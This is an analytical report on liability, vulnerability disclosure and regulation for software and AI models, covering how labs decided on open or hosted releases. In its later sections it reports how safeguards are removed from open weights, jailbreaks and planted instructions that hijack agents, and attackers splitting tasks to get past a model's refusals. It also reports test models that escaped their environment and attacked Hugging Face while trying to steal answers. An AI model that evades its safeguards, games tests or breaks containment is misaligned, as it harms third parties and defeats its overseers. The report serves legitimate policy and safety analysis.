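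In 2017 attackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit bureau, through a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source component. The Apache Software Foundation had published a patch two months earlier, but Equifax had not installed it on the system the attackers entered. Equifax later agreed to pay at least $575 million, and the foundation paid nothing. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed a similar division of liability for software in general, which would hold companies liable for selling insecure products but not the open-source developers whose components they use. Congress has not passed such a law.

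### Publishing flaws to speed up repairs

Someone who finds a security flaw can tell only the software's vendor or make the flaw public. Publication warns users and pressures the vendor to fix the flaw, but it also informs attackers. Many researchers therefore report a flaw privately and publish it after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives vendors 90 days.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models how much time a vendor should get to patch a flaw before the flaw is made public. Customers bear much of the cost of an attack, so a vendor left to itself will release the patch later than is best for society. A deadline can make the vendor work faster.

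*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) measured how publicly disclosing a flaw affects how quickly vendors patch it, using records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of flaws. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, so a vendor with a 10% chance of releasing a patch in a given week would have about a 24% chance once the flaw was public. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, even though their users were no more likely to win damages.

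The result depends on how the researchers adjusted for differences between flaws. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software research, plotted data for 2001 to 2003 that Arora and his co-authors had made available, and the unadjusted curve did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. Such a curve can mislead because, if people report the most serious flaws privately and vendors fix serious flaws first, private reports will seem to bring faster patches even if publicity does add pressure.

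Faster patches also don't protect everyone. In a related study, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used decoy computers to count attacks, and found that attacks spiked after vendors patched previously unknown flaws. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the vendor fixed, then attack users who haven't updated.

Vendors responded to publicity even though they didn't have to pay damages, perhaps because they feared losing customers or investors. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its product, and by more if no patch was ready. In most of these cases outsiders found the flaw and chose to publish it, so the studies support letting outsiders test AI models and report the results. They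 provide less evidence about laws that require a lab to report on itself.

### Telling people about stolen data

Breach-notification laws require a company that loses certain personal data to tell the people affected, though the company can usually keep collecting the same kinds of data. California's law, which took effect in 2003, was the first in the United States, and every state had one by 2018.

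*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, as states adopted these laws at different times. It estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with fewer years of data, found no significant effect. The true effect could be larger if people who receive a notice are more likely to report a theft. The study doesn't establish whether the reduction came from companies protecting data better or from warned customers protecting themselves, for example by freezing their credit.

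Notices can also lead to lawsuits, because people can't sue over a theft they never hear about. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti (2014) studied federal lawsuits over breaches and found that a company's odds of being sued were 3.5 times higher if people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower if the company had offered them free credit monitoring. A company therefore had some control over how much liability followed from its disclosure.

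Many of the laws include a safe harbour for encrypted data. Miller and Tucker (2011) found no fall in publicised data losses among American hospitals that used encryption, and losses from missing equipment and staff fraud rose. Encryption does not stop an employee who has the password, and a hospital that relies on it may become careless about other precautions. An AI safe harbour that rewarded labs for one measure, such as filtering training data, could have the same weakness.

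### Apps that disappeared after the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, imposed continuing duties on anyone handling Europeans' personal data. App developers had to ask permission before using data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and had to let users see, correct and delete their data. Violations carried large fines, but most of the burden came from compliance costs and lost advertising income.

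*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and finds that the number of new apps fell by about half in the quarters after the law took effect. Its model implies that consumers' gains from apps will be about a third lower in the long run. The predicted loss is large because developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed, so when fewer developers try, some apps that would have been popular never appear.

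These figures probably overstate what the law did. Google was removing low-quality apps from the store in the same period, and the two causes are very hard to separate without more data from Google. The model also measures the value people get from using apps but not the value of greater privacy, and NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that European apps became less intrusive.

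The study still gives reason to worry about small AI developers. Compliance that costs €5,000 a year would end an app that earns €1,000 but not one that earns €10 million. Large labs are unlikely to leave Europe permanently over such costs, though some have delayed products there.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Open-source developers made similar predictions about the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for connected devices and software. The Commission proposed it in 2022, and early drafts left it unclear when free software counted as commercial. The Python Software Foundation, which looks after the Python programming language, feared it could be liable for any product that contained Python code. It warned that the potential costs would make it impossible to keep providing Python to Europeans, according to FOSSlife's *Potential Impacts of Cyber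 Resilience Act on Open Source Projects*.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Cyber Resilience Act introduces uncertainty* predicted that some projects would withdraw their code and others would block European users. Many small news sites outside Europe had already blocked European users to avoid questions about the GDPR. Blocks on software would do more damage, because European companies build their own products on code from around the world. The Initiative also explained that the size of the European market would not keep developers there, because a programmer in Nebraska who gives code away does not share in the profit a European company makes from it.

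Legislators then changed the text. The final Act treats free and open-source software as a commercial product only if its maker earns money from it. It does not apply to people who contribute code to projects they do not control. It also creates a category, the "open-source software steward", for organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use.

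| | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor to someone else's project | None | None |
| Open-source steward | Have a security policy, cooperate with regulators, report some attacks | None |
| Manufacturer | Meet security requirements, fix flaws, usually provide at least five years of support, report attacks | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Companies that sell finished products have the heaviest duties. A company that puts a free component into a smart lock must check it and fix any flaws, and should offer the fix to the component's maintainers. This is close to Buytaert's proposal that responsibility should follow control. The Python Software Foundation welcomed the changes in *EU's Cyber Resilience Act Passes with Wins for Open Source* (2024). The Eclipse Foundation's director said he was generally pleased, according to TechRadar's *Open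 source foundations unite on common standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act*.

Guidance from July 2026 clarified the exemption. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a project can have a donation link, or offer paid support separately, without becoming a commercial supplier. But a company that gives software away to make money from other products or services may count as a manufacturer. The Act also generally excludes software that customers only use remotely, so a business that sells a program as a download could often avoid the Act's duties by offering the program through a website instead. Other EU security rules still cover many cloud services.

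The first duties for manufacturers began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The reports go to a national computer security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also tell affected users. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists stewards among those who must report, but the article that extends the duty to them does not apply until December 2027.

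Under the Act, reporting a flaw cannot by itself increase a company's liability, which removes one reason to keep quiet. A victim can still sue over the flaw, and under the EU's new product liability rules a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by missing security updates. From December 2027 manufacturers must also test their products regularly, so they can't avoid the reporting duty by not looking for flaws.

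As of early December 2026, no major open-source project is known to have left Europe or blocked European users because of the Act. This is weak evidence that the rules are harmless, because most of them do not apply until December 2027 and nobody systematically counts small projects that disappear. It also doesn't show that the early warnings were exaggerated, since legislators changed the draft that prompted them. The reporting duty itself seems manageable. Thompson calls it not too bad in the podcast *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson* (Bressers, 2026).

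Exempt developers have still borne some of the burden. In July 2025 a Fortune 500 company sent Daniel Stenberg, the volunteer who created the data-transfer program cURL, a formal request for security information about an old version of its code. He had no relationship with the company (Gooding, 2025, *Open Source Maintainers Feeling the Weight of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act*). Volunteers can ignore such requests, but their projects may lose users if they do, and answering takes time.

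Developers who charge for small apps have more reason to leave, because they count as manufacturers. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026) quotes one developer complaining about having to provide free security updates for at least five years, though the Act allows a shorter period for products that people are likely to use for less time.

### Repairing code and repairing weights

The Act can make the seller of a product responsible for free components because the seller can repair them. The same approach would work for many faults in open models. If a hospital's software supplier finds that its open model reveals patients' records in response to a cleverly worded question, the supplier can add a filter, retrain the model or switch to another one. The supplier and the hospital both want the fault fixed, and the original developer does not need to take part.

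A dangerous capability in an AI model differs from a software flaw because an attacker has no reason to install a patch, and legal duties on downstream companies do not apply to him.

The findings on software disclosure apply better to hosted AI models than to open ones. If a researcher finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model, a publication deadline puts useful pressure on the lab, which can change the model for everyone. The lab cannot repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, even under a deadline, and publishing the finding shows attackers which model to download. Researchers may therefore do better to test an open model before its release, or to report the danger privately to people who can defend against it.

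Such a model is more like a stolen hacking tool than a flawed program. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed for breaking into Windows computers. Nobody could recall it, and a month later attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so computers that had installed it were safe from that route of attack. Defenders can also patch the software flaws that an open model finds, if they patch them quickly enough. Amodei warned that organising a defence against a new biological virus could take far longer.

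## Why AI labs have withheld, delayed or restricted models

AI labs have kept some models closed, delayed others, and kept a few out of particular countries. Some of these decisions came soon after a new law, a lawsuit or a complaint. But labs also restrict models to earn more money, to stop rivals copying them, to prevent misuse, or because a government tells them to. To judge how much the law mattered, one can compare what a lab said with what it did, and check whether the restriction began when the law changed or applied only where that law was in force. One also has to ask whether another cause would explain the restriction just as well.

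Few decisions by AI labs are as easy to explain as OpenAI's withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy in 2023. On 31 March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. ChatGPT stayed available throughout in France and Germany, where its risks and likely revenue were much the same, so those factors probably don't explain the block.

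### Models that skipped Europe

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which interpret images as well as text, in the European Union. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the company's problem was the GDPR, not the AI Act. Meta wanted to train models on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It had sent more than 2 billion notices explaining how to opt out, but in June regulators told it to pause.

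The exclusion, which covers people who live in the EU and companies based there, appeared in the terms for Llama 3.2 that September and again for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* found that Hugging Face's pages for the models also blocked downloads from the EU. But Meta allows companies based elsewhere to sell Europeans products containing the models, and to have staff in EU offices build those products, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

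Meta's exclusion applies only to the EU, which is strong evidence that European regulation mattered, since the company's worries about misuse or rivals should have been much the same everywhere. It is harder to say which rules were responsible. heise online's *Meta* said it was unclear whether the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act (the EU's rules for the largest online platforms) or another law led to the decision. IO+ attributed the Llama 4 exclusion to the AI Act.

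Meta planned to release the models in Britain, which has almost the same privacy law as the EU. A Meta representative told Axios that EU regulators were taking much longer than others to interpret the rules. But Britain also has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so that law may also have influenced Meta's decision.

Later events better distinguish the two explanations. In May 2025 the Irish regulator let Meta go ahead with training on Europeans' public posts, and in August 2025 the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. If the AI Act had been the main obstacle, Meta would probably have kept excluding Europe. Instead, in August 2026 it released the multimodal model Muse Glimmer under a standard open-source licence with no regional exclusion, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because that licence also exempts a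 small model from some of the AI Act's paperwork.

Meta's complaint about training data does not fully explain why it withheld its multimodal models from European developers, because withholding a finished model does not change what Meta trained it on. Meta also released text-only Llama models in the EU during the dispute. It may have withheld the multimodal models partly to pressure regulators. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* describes an open letter in which Meta, Ericsson and Spotify criticised Europe's "inconsistent regulatory decision making", with a focus on open and multimodal models.

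Meta did not say it feared paying damages for misuse, and the exclusion would have done little to reduce that risk, because a criminal in Europe could get the weights from someone in another country.

In September 2025, the Chinese technology company Tencent (2025) published an image generator under a licence that does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. It had used the same exclusion for a video generator in December 2024 and a 3D generator in January 2025. The exclusion evidently worries some users who want to follow the licence. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a software forum, Arunderan asked whether someone living in the EU could publish or sell videos made with the video generator.

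Tencent does not seem to have explained publicly why its license excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. The EU's AI Act cannot fully explain the exclusion, because Britain has no such law and South Korea's parliament did not pass its own until three weeks after Tencent released the video generator. All three places have strict privacy laws, which may be the common factor, though Meta was willing to release its models in Britain. Tencent has also promoted its Hunyuan models to South Korean companies as a cloud service, according to AAP's *Tencent Cloud to Uplift South Korea's Web-based Enterprises*. Offering hosted access without licensing the weights could reflect concern about legal risk, or a wish to have Korean customers pay.

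### Lawsuits and complaints

On 31 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter to Google complaining that Gemma, the company's family of open-weight models, had generated false allegations of sexual misconduct against her. Within hours, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*). Google said it had not intended Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions, and kept it available to developers through an API (Android Authority, 2025, *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*).

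Given the timing, the letter very likely caused the removal. It is less clear that Google was worried about the law, since a senator can embarrass a company or call its executives to a hearing without suing it. But the activist Robby Starbuck had sued Google that month over false statements that he said its models had made about him.

Google withdrew the hosted version and left the weights in circulation. Senator Marsha Blackburn objected in a second letter, reproduced in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. Google later published new open models, including Gemma 4 in April 2026. The worked example predicts the opposite, a move from open weights to hosted access. Google may have expected people to blame it for false statements on its own website, but to blame other companies for false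 statements in their applications.

Character.AI's limits on teenagers are better evidence that lawsuits change what a company offers. Megan Garcia, the mother in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, sued in October 2024, and two families in Texas sued that December. Days after the second lawsuit, the company announced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers. In October 2025, while facing more lawsuits and questions from the Federal Trade Commission, the company said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s the following month.

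These limits applied to the users the lawsuits were about, which neither costs nor competition would explain. The lawsuits and the regulators' questions came close together, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The company also gave up little, since by its own account minors made up less than a tenth of its users. It could exclude minors only because it hosted the service.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, probably more because of high costs than lawsuits. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In court the company named high costs first and possible litigation second. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing power, but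 its monthly revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million. It would have lost money even without the lawsuits, though they may have scared off investors who could have covered the losses.

Character.AI kept its chatbots running during the bankruptcy while it looked for a buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. Regulators may therefore have more influence over the service's future than further claims for damages, which a bankrupt company can hardly pay.

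OpenAI has responded to similar lawsuits by changing ChatGPT while keeping it available. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, which introduced parental controls a month later. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in several of the lawsuits, from ChatGPT. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, so it also had a commercial reason to remove it. According to Tech Policy Press, Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states sued in October. Those cases are too recent to have had a visible effect on releases.

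All these cases mainly concern the output of companies' hosted services. Copyright owners have also sued over published weights. Getty Images argued in London that Stability AI was supplying unlawful copies of its photographs by letting people download Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the weights do not store copies of the pictures. In August 2024, a judge in California had let artists pursue a related claim against the company.

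No publicly reported lawsuit appears to have sought damages from a developer because someone else used its published weights to hack or injure a person. Labs therefore have no ruling for estimating how much they would owe for such harm. Some may assume they would owe nothing, while a more cautious lab might keep its weights closed until a court decides.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have held developers responsible for catastrophic misuse of their models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to be able to shut down every copy under their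 control.

Victims could not have sued under the bill, but California's attorney general could have sought damages, including punitive damages. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model that barely met the $100 million threshold, the maximum first penalty would have been about $10 million. That is half of what the hypothetical lab gains by publishing its weights instead of hosting the model, so damages were the bigger threat.

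Meta and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned legislators that California's SB 1047 would discourage open releases. One fear was that developers could not shut down copies other people had downloaded. The final text did not require them to, but its duty of care still covered modified versions of a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people used them.

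The releases around that time are weak evidence of what the law would have done. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, while the bill was pending, but the bill would not have covered the model. Meta reported that training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than 40% of the threshold, so the release doesn't show that the company was not worried about the bill. Meta published Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 after the veto, but it might have done so even if Newsom had signed the bill.

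Critics had predicted that developers would keep their most capable models closed if SB 1047 became law. The bill was vetoed, but within a year Meta was preparing to keep its best models closed anyway. So SB 1047 was not needed to produce that result, though it might have brought it about sooner. Some legal threat remained, since New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont were among the places that had tried to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse, according to AI Frontiers.

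California's disclosure law, SB 53, had been in force for nine months when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, so the law's reporting duties did not stop a large American lab from releasing a model openly.

### Restrictions with other main causes

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019, saying it feared people would use it to produce misleading news articles and spam. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. No relevant law changed during those nine months, and OpenAI did not mention liability. Critics suspected that the company wanted publicity, and that motive is also more plausible than a legal one.

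OpenAI did not publish another open language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. Özcan and colleagues write that it had planned to release one earlier that summer but announced a delay, citing safety concerns. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was weaker than its best closed ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 as a closed model two days later.

The date of the gpt-oss release suggests that European law had little influence on it. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025, three days after the AI Act's duties for new models began. If it had published a week earlier, it would have had two more years to comply. A company worried about those duties would probably have released the model sooner, although fewer of the duties applied to gpt-oss because of its free licence.

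Meta's retreat from open frontier models has several possible causes. In July 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would be careful about which models it published. The company had also delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest planned open model. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, unlike its Llama models (The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026)).

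Meta returned to open weights that August, but it kept its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed when it launched the model on 12 October. Three days later it published Muse Spark Open, which it described as less capable. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, cited both safety and capabilities when he said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models".

Meta released Muse Spark Open as an open-weight model but kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, observes that this split matches the AI Act's exemption for open models, which excludes those with systemic risk. But providers of models with systemic risk have the same duties whether the models are open or closed, so keeping Muse Wonder closed doesn't spare Meta any of them. Muse Spark Open may not qualify for the exemption either,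 because its custom licence has "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers, but evidently not all, use the model for free (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

Fear of misuse is one likely reason Meta withheld the weights of its original Muse Spark model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) judged the model's risks acceptable for release in Meta AI, the company's chatbot, partly because of safeguards around the service. Those safeguards would not have applied to published weights, and Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing its weights. Revenue is another likely motive, because Meta can charge for access to its best model and use a weaker open one to attract developers.

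Competition with Chinese labs helps explain why Meta returned to open weights. Fortune (2026) reports that Zuckerberg presented them as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*, he also asked for changes to the law on data use and distillation. Such rules affect how a lab trains a model rather than its liability when someone misuses one.

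Meta's public explanations deserve some scepticism. Constantin points out that five weeks before Wang's statement, Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them.

Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models to selected users. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to a group of companies and open-source maintainers so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic said it limited access because of the danger of misuse. That danger is enough to explain the decision, though a shortage of computing power or the prospect of lawsuits over a cyberattack would also push a lab towards it.

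In June 2026 the US government switched off another Anthropic model, Fable 5, then the company's most powerful, according to Constantin. The government acted on the model directly, without waiting for a victim to sue, so neither damages nor a disclosure duty explains the interruption. Anthropic's Fable models were soon back on the market, and by September Meta was comparing Muse Spark 1.3 with a successor, Fable 5.1 (Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The government could interrupt access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic hosted it.

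That month, President Trump also ordered a voluntary review of advanced models before their release. TechCentral.ie reports that the administration missed its own 1 August deadline to announce the details. Even a voluntary review could delay releases, because a lab that refused might expect harsher treatment later. But labs could not prepare for a process the government had not yet described.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing its weights, according to Bloomberg. It had also kept earlier Max models closed while publishing the weights of smaller ones. Alibaba's cloud business is enough to explain the decision. Chinese law evidently didn't require Alibaba to withhold the weights, since Moonshot, another Chinese lab, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month.

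### How much law explains

The table grades the influence of law on each decision. "Strong" means the timing or geography of the decision points to the law and other causes explain it poorly. "Moderate" means law explains the decision, but another cause explains it about as well. "Weak" means another cause is enough to explain the decision by itself.

| Decision | Evidence for a legal cause | Other likely causes | Influence of law |
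|---|---|---|---|
| Meta keeps multimodal Llama models out of the EU, 2024–2025 | The exclusion stops at the EU's border | Pressure on regulators | Strong, mainly from privacy rules |
| Tencent excludes the EU, UK and South Korea, from 2024 | The exclusion follows borders | Selling hosted access | Moderate; which law is unclear |
| Google takes Gemma off AI Studio, 2025 | It acted within hours of a complaint, with a related lawsuit pending | Bad publicity, pressure from a senator | Moderate |
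| Character.AI limits minors' access, 2024–2025 | It restricted the group the lawsuits were about | Bad publicity | Strong, from lawsuits and regulators |
| Character.AI files for bankruptcy, 2026 | The company named litigation as one cause | Computing costs far above revenue | Weak to moderate |
| OpenAI adds parental controls and retires GPT-4o, 2025–2026 | Both followed lawsuits | Bad publicity, few remaining users | Moderate |
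| OpenAI delays GPT-2, 2019 | None | Fear of misuse, publicity | None evident |
| OpenAI delays gpt-oss, 2025 | None; it gave up extra time to comply with EU law | Fear of misuse | Weak |
| Meta keeps its best models closed, from 2026 | The AI Act favours some weaker open models | Revenue, fear of misuse | Weak |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, 2026 | Possible liability for cyberattacks | Fear of misuse, limited computing power | Weak |
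| Fable 5 goes offline, 2026 | The government acted directly | None needed | Strong, but not from liability or disclosure |
| Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed, 2026 | None | Revenue | None evident |

SB 1047 is not in the table because it never took effect. None of these decisions clearly shows that a lab withheld weights because it feared liability for other people's misuse, the response that critics of liability most often predict. But labs have little reason to admit this fear, and outsiders rarely hear about a model a lab quietly decided not to publish.

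### Measuring the effect of a new law

To measure how a law affects releases, researchers would need a list of when each model became available in each country, in which release mode and under what licence. They could then compare places that changed their law with places that did not. The EU's new product liability rules could allow such a comparison, because they start in December 2026 and do not apply in Britain.

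Suppose, with invented figures, that in the year before the change new hosted models reached the EU an average of 10 days after their American release and Britain 5 days after. In the following year, the delays are 40 days in the EU and 10 in Britain. The delay has grown by 30 days in the EU and 5 in Britain, which suggests that the new rules added about 25 days. Researchers would have to analyze the last weeks before the deadline separately, since labs might rush to release models under the old rules.

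This method works less well for open weights, which usually reach every country on the same day. Researchers could instead count licences with regional exclusions like Tencent's, or look at models close to a legal threshold, such as the AI Act's line of 10²⁵ computing operations. If the heavier duties above that line discourage publication, labs should publish a smaller share of the models just above it than of those just below it. Larger models also tend to be more dangerous and more valuable, so the gap would be evidence of the law's effect only if it appeared or widened after the duties began. Few labs train models of that size, so the estimate would be rough.

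Labs' own records would be better evidence of their motives. AI Frontiers suggests that the law could require frontier developers to document "a considered release decision" that accounts for foreseeable risks. A regulator could also ask labs which other release modes they had considered and how much they expected to pay in damages under each. Labs would write these documents carefully because a court might read them. Internal emails disclosed in lawsuits, such as those about Meta's downloads from LibGen, may be more candid.

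## Whether withholding a model makes people safer

Keeping a model's weights private protects people if attackers cannot get a similar model elsewhere and the lab can control its own copy. Events in 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on both conditions. Chinese developers published open models that were close behind the best American ones, and unreleased models broke into other organisations' computers during testing.

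### How long safeguards last on open weights

Removing a model's refusals takes less skill than people might expect. Tse and colleagues note that an attacker doesn't have to collect harmful examples for fine-tuning, because he can prompt the model to write them. Developers have also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but some of these methods failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Once a skilled team has stripped a model of its safeguards and uploaded the result, people with no technical skill can download it.

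*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) counts thousands of such versions on Hugging Face, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to do malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. An attacker can pick whichever model is least protected, so one lab's caution gives the public limited protection.

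In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords.

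These results reflect how much safety training each developer did more than whether the weights were open, since the American group included gpt-oss, which is also open. An attacker who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, and so doesn't need a jailbreak. The hijacking result matters more to ordinary businesses, which want an agent that ignores strangers' instructions and have no reason to weaken it.

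The clearest documented misuse of open weights involves images and video. In the first half of 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 1,286 illegal AI-made videos of child sexual abuse, up from two in the same period of 2024. The foundation said offenders appeared to have fine-tuned freely available models. A company that hosts its model can refuse to let customers train it on such material.

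Hackers have used open models too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that it linked, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The malware used Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for collecting files from the victim's computer. But it reached the model through Hugging Face's API, so in this case a host could have blocked its access.

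### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese lab Moonshot tried to make its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro safer before publishing the weights. It put the model on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had grown as training continued, although Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking tool. The ability came from security material mixed into the general training data and from security tasks in later training. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

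The company then measured the effect on real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the published version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

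The score would have risen by about 57 points from one model to the next without the removal, which cancelled about a sixth of that rise. The model stayed good at ordinary programming, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This fits the view that hacking is harder to filter out than biology.

The cut probably did little to limit what attackers could download that month. By Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The filtered Kimi did not raise the best open score, which an unfiltered version would have raised by almost five points. This was roughly Moonshot's aim. According to Maier, the company did not want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, and said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

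The 81% also describes the model as published. Someone who fine-tunes it on security material could recover some of the lost ability, so 90.5% is a better rough guide to the danger. The comparison is still useful to a court or regulator, because publishing scores with and without a precaution lets others judge whether it was worth taking.

### What hosting prevents

Companies that host their models can see misuse and stop it, though often only after it has begun. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by splitting the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the intrusions succeeded before the company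 banned the accounts and warned the victims.

Biological weapons have caused similar worries. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions the September 2026 revelation that someone had used Claude "in ways that could support" work on such weapons.

Counting such cases would make hosted models look more dangerous than open ones, because hosts keep records and sometimes publish what they find. If the same hackers had run an open model on their own machines, the victims might have noticed the intrusions but probably wouldn't have known that a model was involved. The lack of documented attacks using open models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

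Hosts can also withdraw a model within hours. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The recall was effective but crude, since customers who had done nothing wrong also lost access.

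Monitoring also does little to prevent harm that looks like normal use. OpenAI hosted GPT-4o throughout the period covered by the lawsuits over users' suicides and could read the conversations. A host can prevent such harm only if it looks for signs of it and is willing to interrupt a paying customer.

### Accidents with models that no customer can use

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flawed software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI had switched off the safeguards for the test, and the models were trying to cheat by stealing the answers, according to *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before learning its source. The immediate damage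 was limited, but Booth points out that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

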